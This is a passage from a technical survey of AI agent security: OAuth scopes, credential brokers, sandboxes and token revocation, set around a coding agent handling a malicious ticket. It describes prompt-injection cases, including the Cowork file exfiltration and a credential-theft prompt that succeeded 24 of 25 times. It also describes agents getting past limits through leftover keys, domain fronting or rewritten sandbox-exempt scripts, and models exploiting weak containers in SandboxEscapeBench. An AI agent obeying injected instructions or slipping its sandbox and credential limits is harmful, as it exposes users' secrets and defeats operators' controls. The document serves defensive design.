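The model that proposes the plans may also estimate the permissions they need, and a malicious ticket could influence both the plans and the estimates. A separate component therefore still has to block calls outside the grant, even though better planning can reduce how often an agent needs more authority.

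Tests of permission systems can miss whether another plan would have needed fewer permissions. If researchers fix the plan in advance, they measure only how closely the permissions match that plan. Parkinson and co-authors have proposed showing the agent the downside of each permission while it is planning, so that it has a reason to look for alternatives.

### Asking for more during a task

A narrow initial grant is practical only if the agent can request more permissions when it needs them. The Model Context Protocol (2025) added a procedure for this in its November revision. Suppose an agent has permission to read files and tries to change one. The server rejects the request and returns the name of the missing scope, `files:write`. The agent sends the user back to the authorisation server to approve a new token, then retries the request.

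Under the July 2026 rules, the agent should request the new scope together with all those it requested before, so that it does not lose permissions it still needs. Its authority therefore tends to grow. An agent that reads files, changes one and later deletes another may finish with a token for all three operations, even if it never needs to delete anything again. OWASP's *Privilege Escalation via Scope Creep* (2025) lists such growth among the risks of MCP. The warning signs it gives include scopes with no enforced expiry and no automated review of permissions.

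A server can also cause an agent to request more access than it needs at the start. If the server's first refusal doesn't name the scopes required, the agent requests every scope in the server's published list. That list is meant to be minimal under the specification, but a careless operator may publish every scope the server supports.

The IETF draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026) would bring a similar procedure to Rich Authorization Requests. A service could report that the agent's authorisation details are insufficient and supply an object for its next request, so the agent wouldn't have to guess the right fields. But the service would then be writing the request for access to itself, and the user would have to notice if the request covered more than the task needed.

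According to Flanagan, more dynamic authorisation was another reason the OAuth working group reviewed its assumptions in autumn 2026. Deciding who should approve additional authority is harder when no user is present. Under MCP's rules, an agent acting for a user should ask for the missing scopes, while one acting on its own behalf may either ask or give up. When the coding agent runs its nightly check for outdated components, nobody may be awake to approve a request, so the decision has to be based on a policy.

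At its meeting on 14 September, the group considered an alternative to DPoP in which programs would sign their web requests in a standard format. Neither DPoP nor this alternative would determine how much authority a token's rightful holder should have. Surapani and colleagues want this decided at every tool call, rather than once when the agent receives a broad credential. They consider the main unsolved problems to be enforcement at each tool call and limits on the combined effect of many permitted actions.

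### When limits are too tight

Frequent checks and narrow permissions can stop useful work. Under one of AgentCap's customer service policies, no agent could delete a customer's record, because one rule required the agent to hold another permission first and a second rule prohibited it from holding that permission together with the permission to delete. Suresh and Gao found the conflict with a program that examines a policy before anyone uses it. The policy had only eight capabilities, and such mistakes are harder to find by eye in a larger one.

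Tight limits also interrupt users. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server that refuses a request should list all the scopes the operation needs, so that the user doesn't have to return to the approval page for each one. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related operations into one clearly limited request and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. Without such measures, the extra requests could encourage the careless approval that NIST warned about. A developer who has approved six requests for one bug fix may also give the agent her own token the next time.

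The agent can also look for a way around a limit. When AgentCap refuses a call, it returns the reason so that the agent can try a permitted alternative. This helps if every alternative goes through the same gateway. On the developer's laptop, however, the agent may be able to use an old key in a configuration file, which a narrow token does not restrict.

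## Can an agent use a credential it never holds?

A company can store its credentials in a credential broker, where the agent can't read them. The broker checks a policy before using or issuing a credential for the agent. The coding agent can then change the billing repository without having the token that authorises the change, so a malicious ticket can't get the agent to reveal it.

### One request, step by step

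Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* describes Agent Vault, an open-source broker that Infisical develops. An administrator first stores the code host's real token in the broker, which runs on a separate machine. The agent gets a placeholder, `__github_token__`, and a setting that sends its web traffic through the broker. The bug fix then reaches the code host as follows:

1. The agent writes an ordinary request to change a file, with the placeholder where the token belongs.
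2. The request goes to the broker instead of the code host.
3. The broker identifies the agent and looks for a rule covering this destination. A stricter broker would also check the repository and the action here.
4. If the policy allows the request, the broker decrypts the real token and substitutes it for the placeholder.
5. The code host receives a normal authenticated request and replies.
6. The broker passes the reply back to the agent.

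The agent's tools need no changes, because the broker works on web requests regardless of which tool made them. Infisical says that Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain have adopted some version of this pattern. In a case like NordLayer's, where a coding assistant read whole configuration files, the assistant would have found placeholders instead of credentials for any service behind the broker.

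Agent Vault replaces the placeholder wherever it appears in a request, so the broker doesn't need separate rules for how each service receives its token. But if a malicious ticket got the agent to post the text `__github_token__` as a public comment, a broker that followed this rule literally would publish the real token. Replacing the placeholder only in the header where the token belongs would prevent this. The broker may also need to check replies, in case a service repeats the token in an error message.

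### Proxies, token issuers and custodians

Agent Vault is a proxy that adds secrets to requests. Other brokers issue the agent a short-lived token, and a custodian carries out one approved operation itself.

| | Proxy | Token issuer | Custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | The service's reply | A real token that lasts seconds or minutes | The result of an approved operation |
| Who contacts the service | The proxy | The agent | The custodian |
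| What the service must support | Nothing new | Short-lived tokens | Nothing new |
| Main drawback | Every request takes an extra step, and work stops if the proxy fails | The agent can leak the token before it expires | Somebody must approve each operation or set a standing rule |

A token issuer withholds the long-lived credential from the agent but gives it a token to use instead. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) still recommends this design where services support it, because the agent can contact them directly and the broker does not become a bottleneck. The large cloud providers and GitHub already issue suitable tokens, and GitHub can limit a token to particular repositories.

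### A custodian that needs the user's passkey

A proxy can protect a token without having any evidence that the user wanted a particular request. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, propose a protocol, the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, in which the user signs a description of the operation. It uses passkeys, which are login keys that a person's device unlocks with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. For the coding agent, it could work like this:

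1. The agent proposes an operation *o*, such as changing one file in the billing repository, once, before 10:10. The description includes a fingerprint of the new contents.
2. The custodian adds a random number *r*, which it will accept only once, and sends both to the developer's device.
3. Her device displays the operation. If she approves, her passkey signs the value β below and, in the same step, helps produce a key *W* that can unlock the custodian's store of secrets.
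4. The custodian recalculates β and checks her signature. If anyone has changed the file or the contents since she approved them, the check fails.
5. The custodian uses *W* to unlock the token, sends the request and returns only the result to the agent.

```
β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))
```

H is a hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint, and ‖ joins pieces of data. The label prevents anyone from reusing the signature in another part of the protocol.

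Someone who copies the custodian's disk gets only encrypted data, because the custodian does not store *W*. But an attacker who controls the running custodian can read its whole store, which may hold tokens for several services, because the custodian decrypts all of it during each use. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest running the custodian on hardware that protects its memory.

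The developer can't approve every request by hand, so SUDP also allows standing grants, such as one that lets the agent read her inbox for an hour. An agent under an attacker's influence could use such a grant repeatedly. The custodian's record of the grant also contains *W*, which weakens the protection against theft for as long as the custodian keeps the record.

In a test on one machine, SUDP added 0.76 milliseconds to a request, but the test used software in place of a real passkey and did not include the time a person needs to decide whether to approve the request. Yu and colleagues leave the burden of approval in realistic work for later research. Their security proofs assume that the user's device displays every detail that matters. That is feasible for a payment, but a developer is unlikely to review a 400-line code change on her phone.

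Zhou and Zhang compared SUDP with ten other designs on seven security properties they had defined themselves. SUDP fully met six, and no other design fully met more than two. They caution that a low rating may mean only that a system addresses a different problem. MiniScope, which was not in the comparison, also handles requests without giving the agent reusable credentials. Zhou and Zhang say its grants cover a session instead of one operation.

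### The CB4A draft

CB4A separates the decision to allow a request from the handling of credentials. A policy decision point decides whether to allow the request but never has access to credentials. A "credential delivery point" can retrieve them from a vault, but only acts on a signed decision from the policy decision point. CB4A bases the agent's identity on SPIFFE.

For each request, the agent signs an "envelope" that states the service, action, resource, scope, duration and reason. The policy decision point must ignore the reason, since a manipulated model could write a persuasive one. It bases its decision on the agent's identity, the company's rules and how the agent usually behaves. It approves low-risk requests automatically. A person must approve moderate-risk and high-risk requests, using a security key or passkey for the high-risk ones. The delivery point then issues a token that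 the agent cannot renew and that, ideally, works only with the agent's private key.

Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* describes an agent that reads performance data from Amazon's cloud, queries a database, opens a ticket and sends a chat message. Without a broker, the agent holds four long-lived credentials at once. With CB4A, it gets a read-only token for the performance data that expires after 60 seconds, and it must ask again before it queries the database.

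Hartman argues that an attacker who took over the agent through prompt injection would therefore have only that one token. This holds if the attacker copies the token and has no further influence over the agent, but an attacker who still has influence can make the agent request another token, which the policy may approve automatically. The draft itself warns of requests designed to pass automatic approval.

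Although the abstract mentions ten threats, the appendix lists eleven:

| Threat | Main defence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover of the delivery point | Lock down its machine and erase keys after use | Keys are briefly in memory |
| Late revocation | Make tokens expire quickly | Some services rely on earlier checks |
| Token theft | Tie each token to a private key | A thief may take both |
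| Evasion of approval, or careless approval | Limit requests and test approvers' attention | People still make mistakes |
| False reasons for a request | Ignore the reason | None if implementers follow the rule |
| Combined use of several agents' permissions | Compare activity across agents | A new system has no record of normal activity |
| Changes to the audit log | Keep the log separate from the broker | An attacker may control both |
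| Malicious input to the policy engine | Accept only strictly defined data | Low if the software is correct |
| Pressure to allow requests during a failure | Refuse them, and require two people for emergency access | The company may ignore the rule |
| Impersonation of an approver | Use security keys and signed approvals | Someone may steal the security key |
| Access that avoids the broker | Block direct network connections | Some machines have broad network access |

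The table is a useful list of what a broker's designer has to consider, but the draft reports no tests of a working system. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which means Hartman submitted it himself and the IETF has not endorsed it. In August 2026 the IETF's record showed only the first version, dated 29 March, and no working group had adopted it. The draft was due to expire on 30 September unless updated. Another Internet-Draft, by Sweeney, also proposes combining existing mechanisms to keep OAuth tokens away from agents.

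### Eight requirements and four frameworks

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, did build and test a broker. They assume that an attacker can control everything an agent's model produces, and ask whether the agent can still exceed the authority it received. They consider four threats:

- A confused deputy uses its legitimate authority for an attacker.
- A thief steals a token and uses it elsewhere.
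- Prompt injection leads an agent to obtain or use permissions outside its task.
- An attacker takes over a sub-agent that has more access than its job requires.

From these threats they derive eight requirements. The last column gives their rating of the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 rules on access.

| Requirement | What it means | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| R1. Traceable delegation | Each agent's authority leads back to a person's grant | Partial |
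| R2. Attenuation | Passing authority on can narrow it but never widen it | No |
| R3. Tokens tied to their holder | A stolen token does not work elsewhere | Partial |
| R4. Short-lived credentials | Tokens expire soon after issue | Yes |
| R5. Rotation | The system replaces keys automatically | Partial |
| R6. Prompt revocation | Withdrawal quickly reaches the components that block requests | Partial |
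| R7. Complete audit | A tamper-evident log links each privileged action to its chain of delegation | No |
| R8. Enforcement outside the model | Infrastructure decides what to allow, not the model | Partial |

Dantuluri and Sundi consider R8 the most important. If the model decides which actions to allow, an attacker who controls the model can allow any action.

They also examined LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular frameworks for building agents. For LangGraph, they ran a real program with a scripted agent in place of a model and found that calls outside the agent's task went through. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they read the code that runs tools. By default, all three frameworks were vulnerable to all four threats and met none of the eight requirements. MCP, which they assessed from its specification, offered partial protection against token theft and none against the other threats.

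None of the three frameworks claims to control authorisation, so the finding means developers must add such controls themselves. An independent audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which Dantuluri and Sundi cite, reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph and the related LangChain. Following MCP's specification would not be enough either, and many servers follow it poorly. Dantuluri and Sundi also cite *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), which found that more than 40% of the 7,973 servers it examined offered tools without any authentication.

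The ratings are partly a matter of judgment, and two of the paper's tables disagree about MCP. The second table, which compares nine standards, lists MCP's rules as not addressing rotation or revocation at all but partly addressing auditing, while the first lists the opposite. The broader conclusion doesn't depend on these three entries, because no standard in either table meets all eight requirements.

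### What the broker's results measure

Dantuluri and Sundi combined existing techniques in a broker of about 160 lines of Python. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new, short-lived token that grants no more access than the delegating agent's token and is tied to the receiving agent's workload identity. Every tool call then goes through the broker, which checks the token and records the delegation.

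| Test | Without the broker | With the broker |
|---|---|---|
| Four threats | All succeeded | None succeeded |
| 11 attacks on the broker's design | – | None succeeded |
| 200,000 random or altered tokens | – | It accepted none |
| Actions available to a compromised sub-agent, in 2,000 random scenarios | All 8,100 | 1.5 on average |
| Time per decision | – | 2.6 microseconds |

The researchers' choices determined both numbers in the comparison of 1.5 actions with 8,100. They created an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions and gave each sub-agent a task that needed one or two of them. Without the broker, the sub-agent had a token that allowed all 8,100. If the tasks had needed 200 actions each, a working broker would have allowed 200. Dantuluri and Sundi say that the size of the reduction is not the main result. With their broker, a sub-agent's access depends on its task and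 doesn't grow when the company adds more systems.

The test shows that the broker enforces a narrow grant correctly, but it supplied the correct permissions for each task, so it doesn't show that a company could write such a grant itself. A company would also have to translate real requests into the simple pairs of tools and resources that the broker accepts.

The test with 200,000 tokens is useful for finding programming errors, such as a failure to reject a badly formed token, but it is weak evidence of the signatures' strength. Random guessing would almost certainly fail 200,000 times even against a 40-bit signature, which has about a trillion possible values and is far too weak for real use. The 11 direct attacks are more informative because they include removing a token's restrictions and delegating a token that belongs to another agent. But the researchers chose these attacks themselves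 and haven't released the code, so others cannot easily check what they missed. In another test, a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity.

Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a related product called LLM Shield. The results don't come from that product, which meets the requirements in a different way. The tests of the broker did not involve a live model, and the reported time per decision excludes the delay of contacting a broker over a network.

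The broker would not stop every confused deputy. It refuses requests outside the grant, but it would allow a harmful request within it, such as one that puts a secret in a permitted reply to a customer.

### One broker holds many keys

A broker stores in one place the credentials that an attacker would otherwise have to collect from many machines. Hartman cites the theft from LiteLLM, an AI gateway compromised in March 2026, as a reason to use a broker, but it is also a reason not to use a badly protected one.

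CB4A's separation of duties is only a partial answer. An attacker who takes over the policy decision point gets no stored keys, but can approve requests from an agent they control and receive valid tokens, though these expire quickly. An attacker who takes over the delivery point may be able to read the long-lived keys while they are in use. Hartman calls this second risk irreducible for brokers that issue tokens.

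Secure hardware can make an agent's keys harder to copy. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a separate program that keeps the keys in such hardware and uses a different one for each service, so a key for the ticket system does not work at the code host. The software that runs the agent reads the service's address from the live connection, so the model can't name a different one. An attacker who controlled the program could probably still make it sign requests, but would lose that ability once the company removed them.

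Another option is to split a signing key among several machines. In threshold signing, each machine holds a share of the private key, and a minimum number of machines, such as two out of three, must take part in every signature. They never assemble the complete key, so breaking into one machine is not enough to use it. This works only with services that accept signatures, because a broker must send an ordinary API key or password in full. Splitting the key also provides little protection if an attacker controls a policy component that all the machines follow.

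SUDP also requires two parties, but it does not split a signing key. Instead, the custodian stores data that is useless without the user's passkey. Hartman adds a way to detect a break-in. The broker can store decoy credentials that no legitimate task needs, and any attempt to use one triggers an alert and revokes the agent's real tokens.

Even a broker failure that involves no attack can stop every agent that depends on the broker. CB4A issues no credentials if its policy component, vault or audit log is unavailable. This is safer than letting requests through unchecked, but a company that relies on agents would need spare brokers and a tested emergency procedure.

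Despite these objections, leaving the keys with the agents is no safer. The keys exist either way, and a company can protect one broker more carefully than configuration files on hundreds of laptops. The case for a broker is weaker when a developer runs both it and the agent on her own laptop. Hartman says this set-up has the same trust model as a large company's. Infisical warns that even separate containers on one machine are not enough, because they share an operating system kernel and a single flaw in it could expose the broker's keys. Infisical's warning is more convincing, since a coding agent that runs under the developer's own account may be able to reach the broker's files without any such flaw. *aiAuthZ* (2026) avoids this risk by putting the policies and secrets on a gateway outside the agent's machine.

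### Ways around the broker

A broker can't control requests that never reach it. Agent Vault relies on an ordinary environment variable, `HTTPS_PROXY`, to direct traffic, and a program can ignore that variable. If the coding agent finds an old token in a configuration file, it can use the token to contact the code host directly.

Hartman therefore wants the network, rather than the agent, to enforce use of the broker. Firewall rules can block direct connections to the code host, and the company's name servers can resolve the code host's name to the broker's address. The company can also compare the code host's logs with the broker's to find requests that bypassed the broker. Infisical says the broker should accept connections only from the agents' private network, because anyone who could reach a public broker might use it to send authenticated requests.

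CB4A's recommendations conflict with each other. Its preferred design gives the agent a token to use directly at the service, but the draft also recommends blocking direct connections between agents and services. It lists an agent's direct use of a legitimately obtained token as a way to bypass the broker. The draft also suggests a small intermediary next to the agent, which could resolve the conflict by checking that each outgoing request contains a token from the broker before forwarding it. This would bring back some of the extra work that issuing tokens was meant to avoid.

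Closing the network path also does not revoke old keys. An attacker who obtains one can use it from another machine, where the company's firewall has no effect. The company therefore has to replace the keys that agents used before it installed the broker, and keep the new ones out of the agents' reach.

### An agent can still ask

A malicious ticket can't make the agent reveal a token it doesn't have, but it can make the agent ask the broker to use one. The broker could check whether the request is connected to the user's instructions. *aiAuthZ* requires the user to sign each message and the agent to identify the latest verified message when it proposes a tool call. This helps establish who started the task, but a bad request can still refer to a genuine message.

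*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) proposes recording the user's exact prompt before the agent reads any outside material. The agent can't change that record, so an attacker can't pass off text in a ticket as the original instruction. However, if the prompt is only "fix the bug in ticket 311", the broker has the same problem as a model that writes permissions from the prompt alone, because the details are in the ticket, which may also contain the attack.

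## What does a sandbox protect, and what does it leave open?

A credential broker keeps tokens away from an agent, but an agent on the developer's laptop can still read her other files, start programs and connect to any address on the internet. A sandbox is an execution environment that limits all three. It can hide most folders or make them read-only, and it applies the same limits to any program the agent starts. It usually blocks direct network connections and sends traffic through a proxy, which checks each destination against a list of approved domain names.

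The operating system or virtual hardware enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the model recognising a malicious ticket.

### Four kinds of barrier

Types of sandbox differ mainly in how they separate the agent's programs from the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs make system calls to the kernel whenever they open a file or a connection. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for users of its coding agent Claude Code, rates four types:

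| Type | How it separates the agent | Strength | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | The host's kernel restricts the files and connections a program can use | Good | Very low |
| Container | The agent has its own view of files, processes and network, but shares the host's kernel | Depends on the set-up | Low |
| gVisor | An extra layer handles most system calls before they reach the host's kernel | Excellent if set up correctly | Medium to high |
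| Virtual machine | The agent has its own kernel on virtual hardware | Excellent if set up correctly | High |

How much a sandbox slows a program depends on what the program does. Under gVisor, pure calculation runs at about normal speed and simple system calls take about twice as long, but programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower. Some virtual machines add fairly little overhead. Firecracker, which leaves out most of the usual simulated hardware, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory.

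These ratings are Anthropic's judgement, and three of the four types depend on the set-up. Rashidi describes SandboxEscapeBench, a test in which researchers deliberately weakened containers with flaws such as configuration mistakes and kernel bugs. Capable models could find and exploit these flaws. The result applies to badly configured or outdated containers and is weak evidence of how well a sound one would hold. But even a careful operator can inherit a flaw. In 2024, a bug in runc, a program that many container systems rely on, let a specially built container reach the host's files. In 2026, misconfigured test environments also let agents reach real systems.

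### Three designs from one company

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three different sandboxes. Anthropic's chat service runs code in a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's files. Claude Code uses operating-system rules on the developer's machine. Cowork, an agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's desktop and can access only the folders the user selects. Anthropic chose the stronger barrier for Cowork partly because its users are less likely to understand the commands they would otherwise have to approve.

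Claude Code originally asked for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as the requests accumulated. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that adding a sandbox reduced the number of requests by 84% in the company's internal use. That figure doesn't show how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

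The same 2025 post claimed that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated" and could not steal a user's SSH keys, which developers use to log in to other machines. The default settings don't support a claim that broad. As of October 2026, the sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Sandboxed commands can then write only to the project folder and a few other places, but they can read almost the whole computer, including credential files. The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own file-reading tool, local MCP servers and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain points, run outside it.

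Some development tools, including the container program Docker, don't work inside the sandbox, and most database drivers can't connect through the proxy. A developer can exempt particular commands, but these then run with her full access. If she exempts a script in the project folder, the agent could rewrite it and run it outside the sandbox. Claude Code may also offer to retry a blocked command without the sandbox, although a stricter setting prevents this.

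Running the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine closes many of these gaps, but it can also hide the agent from a company's security software, as happened with Cowork. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

### The coding agent in a container

Suppose the developer puts the entire coding agent in a container. She gives the agent write access to the folder with the billing repository and no access to the rest of her laptop. The network proxy allows connections to the model provider, the ticket system, the code host and the mail service. She passes the API key and the two tokens to the container as environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts.

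| What a malicious ticket might ask for | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the keys she keeps elsewhere on the laptop | Blocked | Those files are not in the container |
| Upload the customer's error log to an online debugging service | Blocked | The service is not on the approved list |
| Change a file that runs when she next opens a terminal | Blocked | The file is outside the container |
| Delete the local copy of the billing code | Works | The folder is writable |
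| Read every customer's tickets | Works | The ticket system's key allows it |
| Change another repository on the code host | Works | Her token covers every repository she can change |
| Email a password stored in the billing folder | Works | The agent can read the folder and use the mail service |

The container protects the laptop well but protects the online services much less. The proxy checks only where a connection goes, so once it permits a connection to the code host, the agent can do anything there that the token allows.

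### An approved address can still leak data

An outside researcher demonstrated a more surprising version of this problem in Cowork, which had to allow connections to Anthropic's own servers in order to work. Anthropic describes an attack in which a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them with the attacker's key. The proxy let the upload through because it was going to an approved address.

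The attacker supplied their own credential instead of stealing the user's, so moving the user's credentials to a broker would not have prevented the leak. The ready-made isolation software worked, but the proxy Anthropic had written itself failed. Anthropic now treats each approved domain as permission to use every function available there, and it added a proxy that rejects requests to its servers unless they carry the virtual machine's own session token.

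A code host presents the same difficulty, since anyone can open an account there and receive files. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak. A program may also be able to bypass the list of allowed domains. By default, the proxy reads the destination name that the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so a program can use a technique called domain fronting to give an approved name while directing the encrypted request to another site behind the same hosting network.

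A proxy that decrypts traffic can check more, but every program in the sandbox must trust its certificate, and somebody has to write separate rules for each service. Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code uses such a proxy for Git, the system that records changes to code. According to Anthropic, the proxy checks, for example, that the agent submits changes only to the permitted branch, and only then adds the real GitHub token. That would stop the agent from changing another repository through the proxy.

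### Why file and network limits need each other

An agent with file limits but no network limits can send out anything it can read. Under Claude Code's default read rules, that could include the developer's SSH keys.

A sandbox that limits network access but not file access can still be bypassed, though less directly. The agent could add a line to a file that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal, and the line would then run outside the sandbox with her normal network access. It could also edit its own settings to add a hook. Anthropic therefore blocks sandboxed commands from changing many startup and settings files, even inside the project folder.

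A project's settings can be dangerous before the agent does any work. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In one case, opening Claude Code in a repository containing an attacker's hook was enough to run the attacker's code. Anthropic fixed the flaws by not applying project settings until the user agrees to trust the folder.

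In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher persuaded an Anthropic employee to paste a prompt that included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and the agent sent the credentials 24 times. The instruction came from the user, so checks on whether the agent was following the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect. Blocking access to either the credential file or the outside address would have prevented the theft. Claude Code's default sandbox would let a command read the file and would require approval to connect to the new address, but an employee who already trusted the prompt might well give that approval.

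Secrets inside the sandbox weaken both kinds of limit. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* points out that people often set keys in a shell startup file, so every command an agent runs inherits them as environment variables. A command can print all of its variables without opening a credential file. Mounting a code folder can also expose secrets, because developers often leave passwords in files such as `.env`, and the agent can read them even if the folder is read-only.

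A leaked bearer token also works outside the sandbox's network limits. Claude Code can hide chosen variables and files or replace them with placeholders, but it has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so the developer has to know where her secrets are.

### Confining tool servers and browsers

Local MCP servers often run with the user's full access, so they should have their own limits. *AgentBound* (Bühler, 2025) adapts Android's permission model to them. A policy defines what a server may use, and a separate engine enforces that policy without changes to the server's code. For example, a server that fetches tickets might need a network connection but no access to the developer's files.

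Bühler collected the 296 most popular MCP servers and found that a program could write policies from their source code with 80.9% accuracy. That would save a lot of work, but the policies would still need review, because a missing permission can break a server and an unnecessary one can be exploited. Since these policies describe what the code does, they could also grant a malicious server the access it needs for an attack unless a reviewer notices. In tests on several malicious servers, AgentBound blocked most of the threats with negligible slowdown.

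ceLLMate sandboxes browser agents, which OAuth scopes don't limit, by checking the web requests the browser sends rather than individual clicks. Rashidi explains that any action that changes something on a site must reach its server as a request. A filter can therefore block the "delete account" request no matter which clicks led to it.

It is hard to know what each request means. Zhou and Zhang note that the precision of both systems depends on how well their policies match the requests and objects they control. A rule against deleting accounts works only if its author has identified the request that deletes one, and a site may change that request without notice. Similarly, AgentBound can restrict the ticket server's access to the laptop, but the server's API key still determines which tickets the server can read.

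### Laptop or cloud?

NIST expects agents to keep running on people's own machines, even though many specialists believe cloud deployments will offer better security services. Developers find local agents convenient, and the agents can use databases and tools already on the machine. A company can also inspect a locally installed tool and keep using the version it inspected, whereas the operator of a remote tool can change it after the company has approved it.

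An agent run in the cloud can start on a machine with none of the developer's personal files or saved logins. The provider can separate sessions from one another, and security hardware can help establish which machine the agent is running on. Keeping a central list of agents is also easier in the cloud. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says that each of the company's cloud sessions runs in a virtual machine and that the user's GitHub token stays outside it.

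Local and cloud agents both send the user's prompts and the files they read to the company that runs the model, unless the model itself is local, so running an agent locally offers less privacy than it may seem to. But a cloud session also places a working copy of the code on the provider's machine, so the customer has to trust the provider's isolation. Anthropic lets companies host the session environments themselves, but they are then responsible for isolation, network limits and Git credentials.

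The cloud seems the better default for unattended work on tickets from strangers, provided the agent gets narrow credentials, because an agent with an administrator's token is dangerous wherever it runs. Running the agent locally makes more sense when the developer is present and needs her own tools, and NIST suggests a tightly controlled container for this. A virtual machine on the laptop is a compromise that isolates the agent more strongly than a container does and doesn't require the developer to upload the whole project.

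### What containment can replace

A well-configured sandbox can replace many routine approvals. The developer doesn't need to approve each test if the tests can change only a disposable copy of the code and can't reach the internet. The sandbox also limits the damage when the model misinterprets her instructions, even if nobody predicted the mistake.

A sandbox can't replace narrow permissions at the services the agent uses. Researchers seldom compare the two directly, so a company that can adopt only one has to decide what it most needs to protect. In the coding agent's case, a container would better protect the keys on the laptop, and a narrower token would better protect the other repositories.

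Isolation also doesn't make the agent's work safe to use. If the agent puts a harmful change in the bug fix and the developer accepts it, the change leaves the sandbox and may then run on the company's servers with the servers' credentials. An overlay filesystem, which stores the agent's edits in a separate layer, lets her inspect them before they reach the original files, but she still has to notice the harmful change.

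## Can access be withdrawn while an agent is working?

Suppose the developer notices that her coding agent is changing the wrong repository, and she disconnects it on the authorisation server's settings page. The server can immediately stop issuing tokens to the agent. But the agent's next change will still go through if the code host has no record that she has withdrawn access, and some work the agent has already started may no longer depend on its token.

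### How a service finds out

Expiry is the simplest way to end access. The code host reads the expiry time in the token and refuses the token after that, without contacting anyone. Expiry works even when nobody has noticed a problem, so it limits how long a forgotten agent keeps its access. But it doesn't help the developer who wants to end access at noon if the token is valid until one o'clock.

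*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009), a standard from 2013, lets a program ask the authorisation server to invalidate a token before it expires. This works well for a refresh token, because the agent can redeem it only at that server. It may not work for an access token, because the code host may check the token locally, using only the issuer's signature and the expiry time, which revocation doesn't change.

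Each time the agent presents a token, the code host can instead check with the issuer whether it is still valid. OAuth has a standard for this too, called token introspection.

The issuer can also notify the services that accept its tokens. Okta's claim that no standard for this exists seems overstated, since the OpenID Foundation publishes a Shared Signals Framework for these messages, and Okta founded a working group there on how identity providers should share them. Even with a common format, the code host has to subscribe to the messages, match each one to the tokens it accepts, and act on it.

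If the agent reaches services only through a credential broker, the company can refuse its requests at the broker without waiting for the revocation to reach each service.

### How many calls get through

The number of calls an agent can make after its user withdraws access depends on how fast it works and how long services keep accepting its token:

```
further calls ≤ calls per minute × minutes until the service refuses the token
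```

For an agent that makes 20 calls a minute, this gives:

| How the code host checks the token | Minutes | Further calls |
|---|---|---|
| Locally, with 60 minutes left | 60 | Up to 1,200 |
| Locally, with 5 minutes left | 5 | Up to 100 |
| With the issuer, reusing each answer for 30 seconds | 0.5 | Up to 10 |
| With the issuer at every call | 0 | Only calls already in progress |

*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) uses a similar formula that adds the time a withdrawal takes to spread. Suppose the developer's decision to withdraw access takes a minute to reach the authorisation server, and the server issues a new five-minute token just before the decision arrives. The agent can then keep working for almost six minutes after the decision, long enough to make nearly 120 calls.

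Even a low number may not be safe, because one call can delete a repository. In the theft that Microsoft described, an agent took only five minutes to go from its first search to stealing data.

Shorter lifetimes also have drawbacks. Over an eight-hour job, an agent needs eight tokens if each lasts an hour and 96 if each lasts five minutes. If the authorisation server fails for ten minutes, every agent with five-minute tokens has to stop, while most agents with hour-long tokens can keep working. The agent also needs some way to renew its tokens, such as a refresh token, and a thief could use that too.

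Checking with the issuer at every call is even more demanding. A thousand agents each making 20 calls a minute would generate 20,000 queries a minute, and each call would have to wait for an answer. If the issuer is unavailable, the service must either refuse legitimate work or accept tokens it can't check. The checks also show the issuer when and where each agent uses its token. Reusing answers for half a minute reduces the load, but Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this way of improving performance.

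A reasonable compromise is to use short-lived tokens for ordinary reading and check with the issuer before any action that is hard to reverse, such as deleting a repository.

### What revocation leaves running

Even if every service refuses the revoked token immediately, the agent may have passed its authority on. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, call anything that can preserve or use authority a "carrier". The coding agent could leave several of these behind, as well as copies of data:

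| What remains | Example | What the company also has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Derived token | The agent exchanged its token for another one at an outside supplier | Get the supplier to revoke the new token, or wait for it to expire |
| Sub-agent | A test agent on another machine has its own credentials | Withdraw the sub-agent's authority |
| Queued job | A reply to the customer is waiting in the mail system | Remove it, or check its authority again before sending |
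| Scheduled task | The agent set up a nightly check for outdated components | Delete the schedule |
| Accepted request | The code host has agreed to merge a change but hasn't finished | Stop the merge, if the host still can |
| Cached data | The agent saved copies of customers' tickets | Find and delete the copies |

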